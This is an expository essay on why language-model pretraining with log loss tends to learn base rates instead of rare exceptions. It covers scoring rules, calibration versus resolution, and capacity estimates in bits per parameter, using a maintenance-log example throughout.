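# When pretraining teaches a model the usual case and not the exception

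## Base rates, exceptions and what pretraining rewards

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the network to better predict each next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

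Pretraining rewards only a lower average prediction error, which a model can achieve in more than one way. It can learn how often each outcome occurs and predict accordingly. It can also learn to recognise the particular cases in which the usual outcome fails. This gives better predictions, but the model has to learn and store more information. A model that has learned only the usual outcome will be right in nearly all cases but badly wrong in a few, and those few may be the ones people care about.

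### What the loss measures

As Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), training goes through a text one position at a time. At each position the model receives the preceding tokens, which make up the context, and spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. The procedure then takes the token that really came next and computes minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. That number is the log loss, also known as cross-entropy. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit, one at a quarter costs 2 bits, and one at 1% costs 6.64. A token at 99% costs about 0.0145 bits, which is almost nothing. Over a text of T tokens the loss is the plain average:

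L = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p(next token | context)

The network's behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. After each batch of text, gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss on that batch, then moves the weight a little in that direction. Nobody tells the network which aspects of the text to pick up on, so whatever it comes to recognise is the result of many of these small adjustments.

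A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probabilities gives the best expected score. Log loss is strictly proper, which means that no other report does as well. So if two forecasters predict the same repeated event, one with the correct probability and the other with a wrong one, the first will have the lower log loss in the long run. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, includes this result as an exercise.

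The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how much the second forecaster loses by being wrong. It is the average extra log loss from predicting with one distribution, q, when another, p, is true:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

Even the best possible forecast of a fair coin has an average loss of 1 bit per toss, because the toss is random. A forecast of 25% heads raises the average loss to about 1.21 bits, and the extra 0.21 bits is the KL divergence. The KL divergence depends on which distribution is the true one. If the coin lands heads 25% of the time and the forecast is 50%, it is 0.19 bits. Training can remove only the KL part of the loss, because the rest comes from randomness in the data.

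### A maintenance log and its error code

Suppose the pretraining text contains a million maintenance logs, and the word "fault" follows 1% of them, or 10,000. One error code appears in one log out of 10,000, so 100 logs contain it, and "fault" follows 99% of the time, or after about 99 of them. The other 9,901 or so faults follow logs without the code, and nothing else in a log's text helps predict them.

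The 1% is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs across a whole class of contexts, ignoring the differences between them. A log with the code is an exception, meaning a context that looks like a common class but in which the usual outcome is wrong. Many everyday generalisations have exceptions. People accept "Birds fly" even though penguins don't, and *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this tolerance as a hallmark of such sentences. The coded log is roughly like the penguin, in that it shares the layout and much of the wording of other logs, but the default answer is wrong. By contrast, when an ordinary log happens to end in "fault", nothing earlier in the log set it apart, so a probability of about 1% was the right prediction even though the unlikely outcome occurred.

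The simplest strategy for a model on these logs is to predict the base rate everywhere, which takes a single number. These predictions also meet a common standard, calibration, which requires that events given probability q happen with frequency q. The model is exactly calibrated because it gives "fault" 1% on every log, and "fault" follows 1% of them. An audit of calibration across all logs would therefore miss the model's error on coded logs, where it gives "fault" 1% and the correct probability is 99%.

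A model can also memorize exceptional cases one by one, which means it gets an example right only because that example was in the training data. For instance, it might store the fact that a log with a particular date, pump number and readings ended in "fault". Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures memorization by how much more often a model gets an example right when trained with it than when trained without it. A memorized log helps if the same log appears again, such as in a copy on another website, but not if a new log has the same code. Some facts, though, can only be memorized. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses biographies of invented people whose birth cities are chosen at random, so a model that hasn't memorized a person's city can only guess it.

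Alternatively, the model can acquire an exception detector, an internal feature (a pattern of activity inside the network) that is active in exceptional contexts and changes the prediction there. It must do both, because a network might represent the presence of the code without this affecting the probability of "fault". A working detector works on all hundred coded logs in the million and on every future one. It does nothing on the other 9,999 logs in each 10,000, so it reduces the loss by an average of less than a thousandth of a bit per log.

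A real model may not fit any one of these descriptions exactly. It might raise the probability of "fault" to 30% after the code, which is well above the base rate but still far too low. It might have a feature that is active for every error code, including harmless ones. Or it might have memorized the three coded logs that appear on hundreds of web pages and treat the rest as ordinary.

### Two kinds of rarity

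People use the word "rare" for two different cases, the coded log and a fault after an ordinary log. The coded log is a rare context that calls for a different answer. A model seldom sees it in training, but the answer after it is close to certain. A fault after an ordinary log is a rare answer in a familiar context. Training supplies 999,900 examples of that context per million logs, and the model should give "fault" a low probability. A detector would be useless here because an ordinary log contains nothing for it to detect.

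Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, help show that these are separate dimensions. They treat a language model as a classifier of contexts, each with its own distribution over next tokens. They measure the spread of that distribution by its "effective support size", the exponential of its entropy, which is roughly the number of tokens that share the probability. "The cat sat on the" has several good continuations, such as "mat", "floor" and "couch". If "fault" and "no fault" are the only two possibilities, the ordinary log and the coded log both have an effective support size of about 1.06, so by this measure they are equally unambiguous, with practically one answer each. They differ in which answer that is and in how often the context comes up.

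In a rare context, the model may have learned nothing specific, so its prediction is wrong. In a familiar context with a rare answer, the model's probability for that answer may be correct, but the model will still hardly ever write it. That can be bad if the rare answer is a good solution to a hard problem. Rarity can also hide a danger. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies the probability that a given query produces some target behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis, and points out that small-scale tests can miss behaviour that appears in deployment. If the probability is one in a million, a thousand test samples will almost certainly show no cases, while a billion requests will produce about a thousand.

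The distinction between the two kinds of rarity depends on what the context contains. Suppose an engineer found that some of the 9,901 unexplained faults came after a slight rise in a vibration reading. If that reading was in the logs all along, the logs of those faults were exceptions that nobody had noticed. If it was never in the logs, no amount of training on the text could separate them from the rest.

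### Frequency and surprise, without consequences

How much a mistake adds to the average loss depends on how often its context occurs and how little probability the model gave to the token that came next, but not on what the mistake would lead to. If the next token is "fault" and the model gave it 1%, the loss on that token is 6.64 bits whether the pump feeds a garden fountain or cools a reactor, the same as for an unexpected surname given 1%.

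Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, criticised maximum likelihood training, which is the same as minimising log loss, for not distinguishing important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking the wrong word from a set of synonyms. The loss can include importance as a weight on each token. Li, Larson and Leach (2026) write it this way in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, and ordinary training is the special case in which all the weights equal 1.

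Pretraining loss weights every token equally, so common tokens account for most of the total. The average loss can fall while predictions of the rarest words get worse, a pattern that *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) attributes to the dominance of frequent words. The consequences of a failure can still affect training indirectly, because people may write more about failures that hurt someone, which makes the relevant contexts more frequent. But the amount people write about a failure does not necessarily match how dangerous it is.

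### What a limited model leaves out

Log loss is still not biased towards base rates. A model that predicts 1% after the error code incurs a high loss on nearly every log containing the code, so a model that predicts 99% does better. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) states the standard expectation that, with enough training data, an expressive enough architecture and effective optimisation, a model's predictions converge to the true conditional distribution. Under those conditions, the model would predict correctly after the error code and in every other exception in the text, however rare or trivial.

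All of the conditions matter, and unlimited size alone would not be enough. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) notes that a model able to represent any function would minimise its training loss by matching the frequencies with which tokens follow each context in the training data. Most long contexts occur only once in that data, and for those the model would give all the probability to the one token that came next. It would record the training text perfectly but be little help in predicting a new log.

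"True" here means true of the text, and text is a skewed record of the world. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites the finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. If technicians skip the log on days when the machine runs smoothly, the log's 1% failure rate overstates how often machines fail, and an ideal language model would still reproduce it.

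Real models fall well short of the ideal. Their most basic limit is capacity, the number of bits of information a model can store about its training distribution. Gu and colleagues define it as the mutual information between the model and the data distribution. A model with N parameters of b bits each can hold at most bN bits, but Gu and colleagues cite earlier measurements that put the practical figure near 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters would hold about two billion bits. Dolma, an open collection of training text that Jurafsky and Martin describe, has three trillion tokens. A billion-parameter model trained on Dolma could therefore store less than a thousandth of a bit per token, and a model a hundred times larger could store less than a tenth of a bit.

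Rare exceptions matter because there can be many of them. A single code that appears in one log out of 10,000 is negligible in the average, but a plant might have 500 such codes, each equally rare, and together they would appear in as many as 5% of the logs. Kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a large share of the data are called the long tail. Feldman describes a category such as "bird" in a collection of images as a mixture of subpopulations, with different species in different settings and from different angles, a few of them common and a great many rare. His standard illustration is the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds, a model that learned only the thousand most common would miss about a third of the data, although none of the other 49,000 kinds accounts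 for more than one case in 11,000.

The number of training steps is limited, as well as the model's capacity. Only about one in ten batches of a thousand logs contains the error code, so a model could have ample capacity for a detector and still finish training without one.

A model with limited capacity may learn to detect an exception, store some of its cases, or go on predicting the base rate. Which of these it does depends on how often the exception occurs, how wrong the usual answer is for it, how many bits it takes to recognise, the model's capacity, and the length of training. Gu and colleagues model a well-trained network as an "optimal bounded-capacity learner", which gets the expected loss as low as its capacity allows. For such a learner, a fact that occurs below a certain frequency is not worth storing. That threshold depends on the fact and on everything else in the text that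 could use the same bits.

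## What a scoring rule pays for detecting an exception

A detector that acts on one log in 10,000 can lower the average loss only slightly. We can use the theory of scoring rules to calculate exactly how much, and whether a different penalty would change which features are worth learning. Much of the theory comes from weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces it to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play".

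### Proper and strictly proper rules

A scoring rule takes a forecast and the outcome that occurred and returns a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the number as a reward. Here it is a loss, so lower is better. Write S(p, q) for the expected loss of forecasting p when outcomes really follow q. The rule is proper if

S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and q

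and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q.

Like log loss, the Brier score, or squared error, is strictly proper. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A fault that the model put at 1% costs 0.99², or about 0.98. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared errors of both answers, which doubles every figure.)

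The absolute difference is an improper scoring rule. According to the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules*, the best-scoring report is 0 whenever the true probability is below one half. A model trained with this rule would therefore give "fault" no chance after an ordinary log. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the answer the model rates more likely is right. It is proper but not strictly proper, because reporting a 1% or a 40% chance of "fault" after an ordinary log leads to the same guess and so to the same accuracy.

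Log loss is also local, meaning it depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. No other strictly proper rule is local when there are more than two possible outcomes. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) give this as the main reason language modelling relies on log loss, though they also train models with other rules.

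### Ranking imperfect models

Every strictly proper scoring rule ranks the true distribution first, but the definition doesn't determine how a rule ranks two wrong forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

The rules do agree in one important case, when two forecasters both make the best use of what they know and one knows everything the other knows and more. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves that the better-informed forecaster then does at least as well under any strictly proper rule. A simulation in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) illustrates this with three forecasters, each with all of the previous one's information and more. Both strictly proper rules tested ranked the better-informed forecasters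 higher. An improper linear score gave the best mark to a fourth forecaster, who was systematically too pessimistic.

So adding a working detector to a base-rate model improves every strictly proper score. But a model short of capacity can often learn only one of two features, neither of which contains the other's information. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* shows that which feature gives the better score then generally depends on the scoring rule. The ranking also generally depends on the rule when the models have the wrong form or contain estimation error.

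The choice of rule also affects what a model learns when the model can't represent the true distribution. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that different rules then lead to different compromises, but that the choice matters little for a model that can represent the distribution and has enough data.

According to *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011), log loss penalises overconfidence more than equal underconfidence. If an outcome's true probability is 90%, a forecast of 81% adds 0.044 bits to the average log loss, while a forecast of 99% adds 0.208. Squared error penalises both equally, since each is off by nine percentage points. Log loss therefore rewards a model for hedging when it can't tell two kinds of context apart.

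### The gain from a detector

Suppose a cue, such as the error code, is present in a share ε of all contexts. The outcome has probability b when the cue is present and a when it is absent. The base rate over all contexts is then

r = (1 − ε)a + εb

A model that can't detect the cue does best by predicting r everywhere, while one with a perfect detector does best by predicting b where the cue is present and a elsewhere. The gain from the detector is the difference between their average losses.

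Under log loss, a correct forecast q of a yes-or-no outcome has an average loss equal to its entropy, H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). The gain is therefore

H(r) − (1 − ε)H(a) − εH(b)

This quantity is the mutual information between the cue and the outcome, which is how many bits one learns about the outcome, on average, from knowing whether the cue is there. It can also be written as

ε D(b‖a) − D(r‖a)

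where D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no forecasts. When the cue is rare enough to account for only a small part of all the positive outcomes, r is very close to a and the second term almost vanishes. The gain is then about ε D(b‖a), the frequency of the exception times the average extra loss from treating it as ordinary.

Under squared error, a correct forecast q has an average loss of q(1 − q). The same subtraction gives a simpler and exact result:

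ε(1 − ε)(b − a)²

For the maintenance logs, ε is 0.0001, b is 0.99 and a is about 0.0099. The divergence D(b‖a) is about 6.5 bits, so the detector's gain is about 0.00065 bits per log under log loss. Under squared error it is about 0.000096. These gains are in different units, so they are easier to compare as shares of a base-rate model's average loss on the final outcome, which is 0.0808 bits under log loss and 0.0099 under squared error. The detector removes 0.8% of the log loss and 1.0% of the squared error.

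An imperfect detector can still achieve much of this gain. Raising the probability of "fault" after the code from 1% to only 30% achieves three quarters of the log-loss gain, compared with half of the gain under squared error. Under log loss, that leaves only a quarter of the original incentive to improve the detector further.

Log loss also gives a substantial reward for detecting an exception crudely. Suppose a detector responds to the dangerous code and also to harmless codes that together are nine times as common. A fault follows about 11% of the logs it flags, and predicting 11% on those logs earns a little over a third of the full log-loss gain. Under squared error, the same prediction earns only a tenth of the full gain.

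### Frequency and surprise

When the outcome is nearly certain after the cue and very unlikely otherwise, D(b‖a) is close to log₂(1/a). This is the log loss, or surprise, on an exception that the model treats as an ordinary case. The gain is proportional to frequency but depends only on the logarithm of the probability a.

Other rules penalize surprise differently. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) derives a third strictly proper rule from boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers into a strong one. If an event happens after a forecast of q, this "boosting loss" is √((1 − q)/q). The table compares the loss from one missed exception under each rule.

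| Probability given to the outcome that occurred | Squared error | Log loss (bits) | Boosting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.980 | 6.64 | 9.95 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9998 | 13.29 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.000 | 19.93 | 1,000 |

Squared error can't exceed 1, so the gain from detecting an exception can't exceed the exception's frequency, however unlikely the model thought the outcome was. Log loss has no upper limit, but it grows slowly, only tripling when the probability given to the outcome falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. Boosting loss grows about a hundredfold over the same range, so a strictly proper rule can penalize surprising outcomes far more heavily than log loss does.

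The gain from detecting an exception is proportional to its frequency under all three rules. If the error code appeared in one log in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the gain would fall to about a tenth. To offset this under log loss, the surprise would have to rise from 6.64 bits to 66.4, so the model would have to start from a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ for "fault" instead of 10⁻². This slow growth in surprise is the main reason a rare exception can't make up for its rarity by being very surprising.

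### A case where log loss and squared error disagree

Suppose a model has room for only one more feature. Feature A is relevant to 10% of all predictions, and without it the two possible outcomes in those contexts are equally likely. It splits the contexts into two equal groups, where the first outcome occurs at rates of 0.4 and 0.6. It might, for example, slightly improve guesses about which of two synonyms a writer will use.

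Feature B is relevant to the other 90%, where the outcome normally has a probability of 0.001. It detects exceptions that make up 0.0005 of all predictions, and in those the probability is 0.999.

Under log loss, the gain from A is 0.1 × [1 − H(0.4)], or 0.0029 bits. For B, the exceptions raise the average rate within the 90% from 0.001 to about 0.00155. Since H(0.001) = H(0.999), the gain is 0.9 × [H(0.00155) − H(0.001)], or 0.0048 bits. Under squared error, the gain from A is 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001, and the gain from B is about 0.0005 × 0.998², or 0.0005.

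| Feature | Gain under log loss (bits) | Gain under squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A: a slight improvement on common, uncertain cases | 0.0029 | 0.0010 |
| B: a complete reversal on rare exceptions | 0.0048 | 0.0005 |

If both features take up the same capacity, the better choice is B under log loss and A under squared error. This can happen with decision trees, which predict by repeatedly splitting the data. Most tree-growing algorithms choose each split by either entropy or the Gini index, which Buja and colleagues show come from log loss and squared error respectively. If a tree had already separated the 10% from the 90% and had one split left, that split would be on B under entropy and on A under the Gini index.

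In this example, the best-known alternative to log loss would do less to encourage learning the exception, which is relevant to the claim that log loss is to blame for base-rate predictions. But if B's exceptions made up less than about 0.0003 of all predictions, A would have the larger gain under log loss as well. That threshold would be higher if B took more capacity than A.

### Decisions at different thresholds

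We can also understand what a scoring rule rewards through the decisions people might make with the forecasts. For example, a plant might inspect a pump whenever the predicted probability of a fault is above some threshold c. If costs are scaled so that a needless inspection costs c and a missed fault costs 1 − c, the best policy is to inspect exactly when the true probability exceeds c. A threshold of 1% therefore suits a plant where a missed fault costs 99 times as much as a needless inspection.

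A theorem that Schervish published in 1989, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, connects these decisions to scoring rules. In the formulation of Buja and colleagues, every proper rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a mixture of such decision costs over all thresholds:

L(y, q) = ∫₀¹ L_c(y, q) ω(c) dc

Here L_c is the loss to someone with threshold c who acts on the forecast q, y is the outcome, and ω(c) is the weight on threshold c. For squared error, the weight is constant. For log loss with natural logarithms, it is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 101 at a threshold of 1% and 4 at 50%.

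When a fault occurs after a forecast of q, everyone whose threshold is above q has missed it. Adding up their costs with the weights for log loss gives

∫_q^1 (1 − c) / (c(1 − c)) dc = ∫_q^1 (1/c) dc = ln(1/q)

which is the log loss again. For a forecast of 1%, half of the total comes from thresholds between 1% and 10%. In squared error, the same range supplies about 17%. Log loss therefore gives great weight to cautious users, who would act on a small chance of disaster. Buja and colleagues describe this as a heavy reliance on extreme probability estimates, and note that it has caused trouble in logistic regression, a simple statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes.

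One could choose ω to suit a particular decision, which Buja and colleagues expect to help rigid models, such as linear ones, more than flexible ones. But ω depends only on the threshold, and the average over the training data still weights each context by how often it occurs, so no choice of ω can single out a reactor's logs.

### Calibration and resolution

Bröcker shows that the average of any strictly proper score breaks down into three parts:

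average loss = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the loss from predicting the base rate everywhere. Resolution measures how far the actual outcome frequencies, grouped by forecast, differ from the base rate. A model has high resolution if it gives different forecasts to contexts in which different things happen. Miscalibration measures the gap between each forecast and the frequency with which the outcome follows it. (Bröcker calls this last part the reliability term, although a larger value means a less reliable forecast.)

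For log loss, resolution is the mutual information between the forecast and the outcome, so a perfectly calibrated detector lowers the loss by exactly the resolution it adds. Three models of the maintenance logs show how calibration and resolution combine.

| Model | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Average log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every log | 0.08079 | 0 | 0 | 0.08079 |
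| 99% after the code, 0.99% elsewhere | 0.08079 | 0.00065 | 0 | 0.08014 |
| 30% after the code, 1% elsewhere | 0.08079 | 0.00065 | 0.00017 | 0.08031 |

The base-rate model is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, like a weather forecast that gives the historical frequency of rain every day. The model that predicts 30% after the code has full resolution, because its forecasts separate the coded logs from the rest. It is miscalibrated, but its loss is lower than the base-rate model's, so anyone who compared the two on calibration alone would choose the worse model.

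To have any resolution, a model must use some feature that distinguishes one log from another. It can be calibrated without one, so calibration is weak evidence that it has learned the exceptions.

The traditional breakdown is exact only if forecasts take a limited set of values, but on real data a model may produce a different probability for almost every case. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) gives a version that is exact whatever values the forecasts take. It also explains that weak resolution appears as long horizontal stretches in a plot of observed frequencies against forecasts, because the observed frequency stays the same while the forecast changes.

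### Grading only the disasters

Judging a model only on the cases that matter, such as the logs that ended in a fault, would reduce the influence of frequency on the score, but it would also give a perfect score to a model that predicts "fault" with certainty after every log.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the problem with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know in advance and random noise. The "perfect" forecaster knows the first part and allows correctly for the noise. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the overall distribution, like a base-rate model. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but shifts every forecast up by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

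| Forecaster | Log loss on all cases (natural logarithms) | Log loss on the highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is far behind when all cases are scored but comes first when only the highest outcomes are. An honest forecaster who expects the public to look only at disasters therefore has to choose between honesty and a good reputation. The bias also arises when no one is dishonest. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a shop that reviews its forecasts only on days when the strawberries sell out by noon will find that they were too low, even if they were calibrated.

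Multiplying a proper scoring rule by a weight that depends on the outcome makes the rule improper. According to Lerch and colleagues, the forecast that then scores best is the true distribution multiplied by the weights and rescaled to add up to 1. If faults counted 99 times as much as other outcomes, a model would score best by giving "fault" a probability of 50% after a log where the true probability is 1%. Giving extra weight to particular next tokens in a training loss has the same effect.

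Weighting logs by context doesn't change the best forecast. If every log that contains the error code counts 99 times as much, the weight multiplies the loss for both "fault" and "no fault", so 99% is still the best forecast after the code. We can therefore grade a model on just the 100 logs with the code, but not on just the 10,000 logs that ended in faults. Someone still has to identify the exceptional contexts without looking at their outcomes.

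Some proper rules also concentrate on extreme outcomes, such as the censored likelihood score, which scores the forecast in detail above a chosen level and treats everything below it as a single outcome. With this score, Lerch and colleagues ranked the forecasters correctly again, with the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last. More surprisingly, ordinary log loss was often better than the specialised scores at telling a true forecast from a false one. When one of the two forecasts is the true distribution, a theorem by Neyman and Pearson implies that a test based on their likelihood ratio has the greatest power, and comparing log losses comes close to that test. Although log loss uses the evidence about rare cases well, there is very little such evidence.

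### What an average can't reveal about extremes

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove a more basic limit. Let G be the true distribution, and let a forecast mix in a small share λ of some other distribution F. For any proper rule, the forecast's extra loss is at most

λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]

The bracket is the extra loss from forecasting G when F is true. If it is finite, the whole expression goes to zero as λ does. Log loss has a simpler bound that doesn't require this condition. The extra loss is at most log₂(1/(1 − λ)), which is about 1.4 millionths of a bit when λ is one in a million.

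The worst case doesn't shrink in the same way. Suppose that under G no repair takes longer than 30 days, while under F some take up to three years. The longest possible repair in the mixture is three years, however small the share of F. Brehmer and Strokorb call a property like this a max-functional, because its value for a mixture is the larger of the values for the two parts. They show that under every proper scoring rule, including those designed to emphasise extremes, forecasts can differ enormously in such a property and still have almost identical expected scores.

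The theorem is narrower than its title may suggest. Its proof uses a forecast with an extreme tail that the true distribution lacks. Log loss can penalize the reverse error, leaving out a real danger, much more heavily, and the loss is infinite if an outcome given zero probability happens. But a language model seldom gives any outcome a probability of exactly zero. If an outcome has a true chance of one in a million and a model puts it at one in a billion, the average extra loss is only about 8.5 millionths of a bit. Brehmer and Strokorb also point out that many users care about less extreme quantities, such as a high percentile, which scores can assess.

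Small differences are hard to measure, too. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which evaluates recent models that predict from tables of data, still lists the need for large samples as a limitation of scoring rare events. It would take a test set of about 40,000 maintenance logs to show with reasonable confidence that the detector lowers the average log loss, because a smaller set would contain fewer than about four coded logs. Someone who already knew about the code could instead collect a few coded logs and look at them.

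Wessel and colleagues found similar limits in practice when forecasting British wind speeds. They trained simple statistical models, neural networks and more flexible generative models, but none gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Adding a penalty for miscalibrated extremes to the training loss improved those forecasts but made forecasts of ordinary winds worse.

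## How limited capacity decides what is left out

A detector for the error code lowers the average loss by 0.00065 bits per log. Whether a model with limited capacity learns this detector depends on how many bits the model can store and what else it could use them for.

### Measuring capacity

To find out how much a model has stored, researchers need to know how much information its training data contained. Nobody knows this for ordinary text, so they make up data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote a program that invents people and draws each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender at random. It takes about 47.6 bits to specify one person's details, and nothing in one biography helps predict another. After training, Allen-Zhu and Li added up a model's log loss on only the tokens that carry the facts. If the model's uncertainty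 about a person has fallen from 47.6 bits to 7.6, it has stored 40 bits about that person. (The full calculation also counts what the model knows about which names exist.)

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each lost almost nothing, but rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. But when each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored 1 bit per parameter. The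 2-bit capacity therefore applies to thoroughly trained models, and a rare fact may never get that much training.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every string contains exactly 704 bits. As they added strings, the amount each model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.5 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic raised the average only to 3.83. Morris and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best weights.

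*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies a similar test to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people train on top of a finished model. It estimates that an adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model, can store at least 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. With the largest set of strings, an adapter on a smaller model failed to store any individual string within 16,000 training steps. It still got better at predicting random strings it had never seen, and the average number of bits needed to encode one fell from 1,068 to about 840. The adapter had partly learned the overall statistics of the data without memorizing any individual string.

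*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a much lower figure, for small models that had to memorize random labels.

| Source | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 exposures | about 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings, in an adapter | at least 2.0 |
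| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 to 0.83 |

The highest estimate is almost five times the lowest, so "2 bits per parameter" is only an approximation. But in the studies that varied model size, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

### The knapsack

The knapsack problem is to choose items for a bag with a weight limit so that their total value is as high as possible. If the items can be divided, like rice or flour, the best method is to pack them in order of value per kilogram until the bag is full. Gu and colleagues treat a well-trained language model as the solution to such a problem. The bag is the model's capacity, the items are pieces of information about the text, and the value of an item is how much it reduces average loss.

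Let F(M) be the lowest average loss that any learning procedure can reach if the resulting model holds at most M bits about the data. Suppose that the text contains a number of unrelated facts, that each comes up with the same frequency p, and that it would take H bits to store them all. Gu and colleagues prove that

F(M) = C + p · max(H − M, 0)

where C is the loss that remains when the model knows every fact. Each bit of capacity lowers the loss by p until there are no facts left to store. In this case there is no threshold. A model with twice the capacity stores twice as much, as in the experiments with nothing but biographies.

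Now let the facts make up a share r of the text, with web text as the rest. Write F_web(M) for the lowest possible loss on the web text with M bits, and V(M) for the reduction in that loss from one more bit. V never increases with M, because the best model uses its first bits on whatever helps most. Suppose a model has used all of its capacity on web text. Moving one bit to the facts would lower the average loss by rp, since a share r of the text now benefits at a rate of p per bit. It would also raise the average loss by (1 − r)V(M). The theorem follows from comparing the two:

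- if rp < (1 − r) · V(M), the best model stores none of the facts;
- if rp > (1 − r) · V(M − H), the best model stores all of them.

Between these conditions, the best model may store some of the facts. If all the facts would fill only a small part of the capacity, V(M) and V(M − H) are almost equal, so a slight increase in the facts' frequency can take the best model from storing none of them to storing all of them.

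To get a formula for the threshold, Gu and colleagues assume that the loss on web text follows a power law, F_web(M) = C + A·M^(−α), as language models' losses roughly do. Then V(M) = αA·M^(−(1+α)). The overall frequency of a single fact is f = rp, so when r is small a fact is worth storing only if f exceeds

f_threshold ≈ αA · M^(−(1+α))

A larger model has already learned the most useful regularities of web text and gains less from each further bit, so rarer facts become worth storing. Because α is positive, doubling the capacity more than halves how frequent a fact must be to be worth storing.

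### Biographies in web text

Gu and colleagues tested the theory on models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with the architecture of Pythia, a family of open research models. They mixed synthetic biographies, much like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, into a large collection of educational web pages. To check whether a model knew a fact, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as one about a person's birthplace, and accepted only an exact answer. Random guessing would get 0.44% right.

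In one set of runs, a 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies. These are the averages over three repetitions with different random seeds:

| Biographies' share of the training text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

When biographies made up 20% or less of the training data, the model did no better than guessing. A 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies had an even sharper transition: its recall rose from near zero when the biographies' share was 30% to about 80% when it was 40%. With the share fixed, recall stayed near zero for models up to a critical size, then rose quickly to over 60% for larger ones. The critical size was smaller when the biographies' share was larger.

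The 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits of random facts, and a 70-million-parameter model could hold 140 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, so a shortage of space can't explain the failures. According to the knapsack account, the model stored none of these facts because using each bit of capacity for web text lowered the loss more.
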